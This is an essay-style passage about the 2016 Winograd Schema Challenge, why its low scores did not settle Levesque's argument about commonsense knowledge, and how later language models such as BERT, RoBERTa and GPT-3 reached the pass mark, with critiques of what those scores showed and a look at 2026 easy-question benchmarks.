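Some errors came from missing knowledge. In one passage, someone has put tulip bulbs into hamburgers "because you thought they were onions". Dhondt's program compared bulbs and hamburgers with onions to see which was more similar, but its database had nothing about onions. Dhondt blamed most failures on language: flaws in his grammar rules, long sentences with interruptions, and the contest's file format. He concluded that the passages mixed too many difficulties for anyone to tell whether a score reflected language skills or common sense.

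### A higher score after the contest

In their November paper, Liu and colleagues reported 40 correct answers (66.7%) on the contest's 60 questions, which the organisers had by then published. In July, that score would have been just enough for one of the smaller prizes.

The team tried two collections of text, Wikipedia and a set of books. They tested each with no added knowledge, with each of three knowledge sources alone, and with all three together. The sources were the cause-and-effect pairs, ConceptNet (a network of everyday facts, such as that people use cars for driving) and WordNet (a dictionary that records relations such as synonyms). The team also tried three ways of choosing an answer: measuring the similarity of vectors directly, using the network trained on OntoNotes, and combining the two.

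This gave 30 results, from 46.7% to 66.7%. With Wikipedia and the combined method, the program got 32 of the 60 questions right without added knowledge and 40 with all three sources. Always choosing the first-mentioned candidate would also get 32 right. Every knowledge source improved the score with both collections of text and all three methods. That is better evidence that the added knowledge helped than any single score, although all 30 results depend on the same questions.

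The 66.7% is probably too high, since it is the best of the 30 and the team reported no separate questions for choosing the settings. Luck alone is still an unlikely explanation, because a guesser would get 40 or more right less than once in a thousand attempts. The network trained on OntoNotes with Wikipedia and the full set of cause-and-effect pairs may offer a fairer comparison with the contest. It had the same design as the July entry but more data, and it got 37 right instead of 35.

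## Did the result support Levesque's view?

No program came near the pass mark in July 2016, as one would expect if Levesque was right. He had argued that people use background knowledge to resolve pronouns like those in the contest, and that statistics over text could not replace that knowledge. But low scores can have many causes, and the organizers drew more limited conclusions from them than one might expect.

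### What people said at the time

Ortiz told IEEE Spectrum that the best score was "a bit better than random" but not good enough, and that it showed how hard an apparently simple problem was. He did not expect any program to pass the next contest. He mentioned the claim that every intelligent program will need commonsense knowledge only as a reason to think that progress on the test would lead to better personal assistants, and he did not say that the scores had confirmed the claim.

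Marcus called the result "unsurprising". MIT Technology Review gave two reasons: writing down commonsense knowledge by hand takes impossibly long, and computers can't easily learn about the world from the statistics of text. Marcus found it notable that Google and Facebook had stayed away, even though their researchers had suggested they were making major progress on language. He said the companies might have "waltzed into this room and got a hundred percent", but that would have astounded him. Morgenstern was "delighted to see deep learning used".

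In their report for *AI Magazine*, Davis and colleagues wrote that resolving these pronouns correctly "appears to rely on" a solid base of commonsense knowledge and the ability to reason with it, citing the example of the water bottle and the backpack. They listed the scores but drew no conclusion about knowledge from them. In Artificial Detective's *winograd schema challenge 2016 results* (2019), Dhondt, who had entered the contest, called any conclusion from the scores alone "premature" and wanted to know which kinds of question the programs had handled better or worse.

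Levesque doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the result. His book *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* came out in 2017. According to a short notice by Joshua New of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, it argues that AI developers must move beyond analysing large quantities of data and build systems that rely on common sense. The book again proposes Winograd schemas as the test. Levesque already held this position before the contest, so the book doesn't show what he thought of the scores.

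### From low scores to missing knowledge

A supporter of Levesque could argue from the contest as follows. People find the questions easy because they have commonsense knowledge. The programs had little of it and did badly. Therefore a program needs commonsense knowledge to do well.

Even the best program scored too far below people for bad luck to explain the gap, so all six lacked something that ordinary readers have. A program that could answer 90% of such questions would score 35 or fewer out of 60 less than once in a billion attempts.

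We can't tell from the scores why the programs failed, and some of the wrong answers came from mishandled names and punctuation. More importantly, Levesque's opponents could have predicted the same result. Suppose someone in early 2016 thought two views equally likely: that a program can pass only if it has commonsense knowledge, and that a program trained on enough text can pass without it. Under the first view, all six entries would almost certainly fail. They would very likely fail under the second too, because none of them was a large language model. If those probabilities are 100% and 90%, six failures move the odds only from 1:1 to 10:9 in favor of the first view.

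A neural network finished ahead of the rule-based programs. The contest could have helped decide between the views if programs built on explicit knowledge had beaten programs trained on text, but the order was, if anything, the reverse. The result doesn't clearly favor statistical methods, because Liu's network also used cause-and-effect pairs.

Kocijan and colleagues later wrote that most of the other entries did no better than chance on new examples because they contained only the specific knowledge needed for the published ones. This explanation doesn't fit Isaak's entry well if the entry worked as its published description suggests, searching Wikipedia for new rules as it went. Even where the explanation is right, it doesn't favor either explicit knowledge or neural networks, because supporters of explicit knowledge could say that the programs had too little of it, and supporters of neural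 networks could say that Liu's had seen too little text.

The small field also limits what anyone can infer from the result. Only four teams competed in the summer of 2016, and their scores don't establish how well their methods could ever do.

No contestant faced a Winograd schema, the kind of question on which Levesque had based his argument. Liu's method later scored 52.8% on a standard set of 273 schema halves, where guessing averages 50%, according to results collected by Kocijan and colleagues. *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning* (Trinh and Le, 2018) reports that adding labelled training data and knowledge bases to such a system raised its score by about 19 percentage points on the contest questions, which used passages from books, and by three on the schemas. The schemas' paired sentences were evidently harder, as their designers had intended.

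### The end of the contest

The organisers announced a second contest for February 2018, at the AAAI conference in New Orleans, but it never took place. *Commonsense Reasoning* states that the competition was "offered at AAAI 2018", while the organisers' web page lists only the 2016 contest. Neither explains what happened, so it isn't known whether too few teams entered. Nuance also withdrew its sponsorship, and by 2019 the $25,000 prize was no longer offered.

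Research on the questions continued without a prize, and some of it used explicit knowledge. Kocijan and colleagues credit a 2018 program by Ali Emami and others as the first to beat chance on all 273 schema halves. The program searched the web for relevant knowledge, followed fixed rules and scored 57.1%. A 2019 system by Arpit Sharma better supports Levesque's position, because it answered most of the questions using explicit knowledge and reasoning, although people had to do the hardest part of the work. Its reasoning procedure solved 84.2% of 285 schema halves when people supplied the background knowledge and translated the sentences into a formal notation, but fewer than half when software did the translating.

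### Language models reach the pass mark

Language models did not need such help. Trinh and Le replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and used a language model to determine which of the resulting sentences was more probable. For the suitcase example, the model compares the probabilities of "because the trophy is too big" and "because the suitcase is too big".

In May 2019, Vid Kocijan and others reached 72.5% on the 273 published schema halves with BERT, a Google language model that they had trained further on pronoun questions. Kocijan was then a graduate student, and Ed Hovy had predicted that a graduate student would solve the challenge. In November, three years after the contest, Keisuke Sakaguchi's group reached 90.1% with a newer model, RoBERTa. This met the score required for the grand prize, on the kind of questions meant for the second round. The group had first trained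 RoBERTa on WinoGrande, its collection of about 44,000 questions that paid online workers had written in the style of Winograd schemas.

Researchers also tested BERT on the 60 questions from the contest. Kocijan, Camburu and colleagues (2019), in *WikiCREM*, compared its results before and after extra training. They collected 2.4 million Wikipedia passages in which a person's name is repeated, hid one of the later occurrences, and trained the model to choose between the hidden name and another name from the passage. This required no hand-labeled pronouns, but their best models also learned from existing collections of pronoun questions. He, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *A Hybrid Neural Network Model for Commonsense Reasoning*, combined two ways of using BERT. One estimates how probable each candidate is in the pronoun's place, and the other measures how similar in meaning the candidate and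 the pronoun are in context.

| System | Contest questions correct, out of 60 | Published schema halves |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, contest method | 35 (58.3%) | 52.8% |
| Trinh and Le | 42 (70.0%) | 63.7% |
| BERT without extra training | 43 (71.7%) | 61.9% |
| BERT with WikiCREM and other pronoun data | 52 (86.7%) | 70.0% |
| He and colleagues | 54 (90.0%) | 75.1% |

With 54 correct answers, He and colleagues' system would have qualified for the second round under the 2016 rules. It would probably have failed there, since it answered only three-quarters of the published schema halves correctly. The scores in the table's middle column also need some caution, because a difference of two answers out of 60 means little. The questions had also been public since 2016, and their passages came mostly from published books, which may have been in a language model's training data.

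The row for BERT without extra training is the most informative about Levesque's argument. BERT had learned only by predicting hidden words and judging whether one sentence followed another. Like Liu's program, it was trained partly on Wikipedia, but it got eight more questions right than Liu's best entries. Text held more of the information needed to resolve pronouns than the 2016 programs had extracted.

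### Were the gains real?

Some researchers doubted that the new scores showed any common sense. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) attributed the scores to three causes, each of which they tested: lenient scoring, clues that the question writers had overlooked, and knowledge that the models picked up from training on thousands of similar questions.

They first changed the scoring so that a program earned a point only if it got both halves of a schema right, which lowers the chance score from 50% to 25%. A RoBERTa model trained on WinoGrande had answered 89.7% of the halves correctly, but it got both halves right in only 79.4% of the pairs. These percentages correspond to 28 wrong answers, each in a different pair. In each of those pairs, the model must have chosen the same candidate for both halves, so changing the special word did not change its answer.

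However, the lower figure is less damaging than it looks. If a program gets 89.7% of halves right and its mistakes fall at random, it will get both halves right in about 80% of pairs (0.897 × 0.897 ≈ 0.80). A careful person who made occasional slips would also score lower on pairs than on halves.

The search for overlooked clues produced stronger evidence. Elazar and colleagues removed essential parts of each sentence and had the model choose between the two candidates as before. With the candidates' names removed, the trophy sentence became "doesn't fit into because it is too large", and RoBERTa got both halves right in 40.4% of pairs. With only the pronoun's clause left ("because it is too large"), it got both right in 33.9%. Nobody could work out the answer from such fragments, so a model that beats chance must be using something other than the situation described.

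Some schemas contained giveaways. In one, Sam has broken both ankles and is walking with crutches, and "they" should be "unnecessary" in a month or so. The word "unnecessary" suggests crutches regardless of the rest of the sentence. The model may instead have succeeded on the trophy fragments because it had memorised that example, which appears all over the web.

These clues account for only part of the score. If the model had used them to solve some pairs and guessed the rest, a score of 40.4% would mean it solved about a fifth of the pairs with them, since (0.404 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 0.2. It got nearly four-fifths right when given the full sentences.

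To test the third explanation, Elazar and colleagues used models with no training on pronoun questions. They replaced the pronoun with the correct answer, hid the special word and had the model choose it, for example by deciding whether the trophy is too "large" or too "small". On WinoGrande, none of the six models got both halves right in more than 20.8% of pairs, which is below chance. Training on more WinoGrande questions raised scores only slowly. The researchers concluded that models had learned much of their apparent common sense from the training questions, which they thought was a poor way to acquire it. For example, a question about a steel house may teach a model that steel is hard, but it won't teach it anything about styrofoam.

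Elazar and colleagues' summary, that popular models "perform randomly", fits the WinoGrande results but not those on the original schemas. On the original schemas, the best untrained model, ALBERT-xxlarge, got both halves right in 57.6% of pairs, and in 54.8% after the removal of questions that earlier researchers had found easy to solve by word association. Guessing would get both halves right in about 25% of pairs. Elazar and colleagues gave more weight to WinoGrande because it contains fewer giveaways, but they acknowledged that unnatural wording, such as a question comparing a "steel property" with a "wooden property", might explain some of the low scores. Kocijan and colleagues also found WinoGrande questions that were badly written, hard to understand or solvable by word association.

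A result from GPT-3, a much larger language model from 2020, further weakens the third explanation. The model scored 88.3% on the published schema halves when given at most a few dozen examples, too few to supply many facts. But its training text included some of the schemas, so Elazar and colleagues advised taking the score "with a grain of salt".

### What the organisers conceded

Two of the three organisers, Davis and Morgenstern, had changed their minds about the test by the time they wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* with Marcus, Kocijan and Thomas Lukasiewicz, a computer scientist at TU Wien and Oxford. Levesque and Ortiz did not co-write the paper, so its concessions are not theirs.

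Kocijan and colleagues conceded that Hofstadter and the other early critics had been right. They judged that the challenge had succeeded in posing questions that people find easy and that anyone can mark, but had failed as a test of commonsense reasoning. The designers had assumed that because people use commonsense knowledge to resolve these pronouns, a computer must do so too. Kocijan and colleagues wrote that it was "a mistake" to treat such knowledge as a prerequisite.

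They also found the questions too narrow. Only one schema involves reasoning about what one person knows of another's beliefs, and the collection barely covers farming or crafts such as knitting. They admitted that a language model able to solve the existing schemas would quite possibly solve schemas on these subjects too. Finally, they concluded that a test problem needs a solid argument connecting it to the ability it is meant to test, and that tests that are easy to mark often prove less.

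The group's opinion of machines hardly changed. They maintained that common sense remained one of the major challenges for AI and that there was little evidence that language models could reason with it consistently. A person who knows that a large object won't fit into a small container can use that fact to understand a story, pack a van or program a robot, while a model might be able to use it only to resolve pronouns. They cited studies in which models that chose the right answer to a schema often couldn't pick the correct explanation for it.

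Failure in 2016 can be a sign that programs lacked common sense even if success in 2019 is no sign that they had it. If anyone with common sense and a good command of English can pass, then a program that fails must lack at least one of them, but a program that passes doesn't necessarily have both. This defence keeps only the weaker half of the original claim, and the contest still can't show which of the two the 2016 programs lacked.

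The judgment that language models lack common sense must therefore be based on other tests. The examples in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* come from models that are now several generations old.

### Easy questions in 2026

More recent tests show a much smaller gap between models and people. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and verbal tricks, which its makers chose because people without special training did better on them than the leading models. Nine people averaged 83.7%, and Anthropic's model Claude Fable scored 81.9%. By November 2026, the SimpleBench team had crossed out its statement that people outperform every model tested. Nine people are too few to show whether a two-point difference is real, but no comparison of this kind was close in 2016.

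In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), all at Google, tested whether models answer easy questions reliably. They wrote 544 questions in families of four close variants and gave them to 18 models. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to answer every variant in a family correctly on every try. The variants serve much the same purpose as Levesque's paired sentences, because a model that gets one right by luck or a shortcut is likely to get another wrong.

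The 86% does not measure how reliably these models handle everyday questions in general, because the exam concentrates on known weak spots. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. The exam is also not mainly a test of the knowledge that interested Levesque. Only 16 of the 544 questions fall under commonsense and physical reasoning, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.
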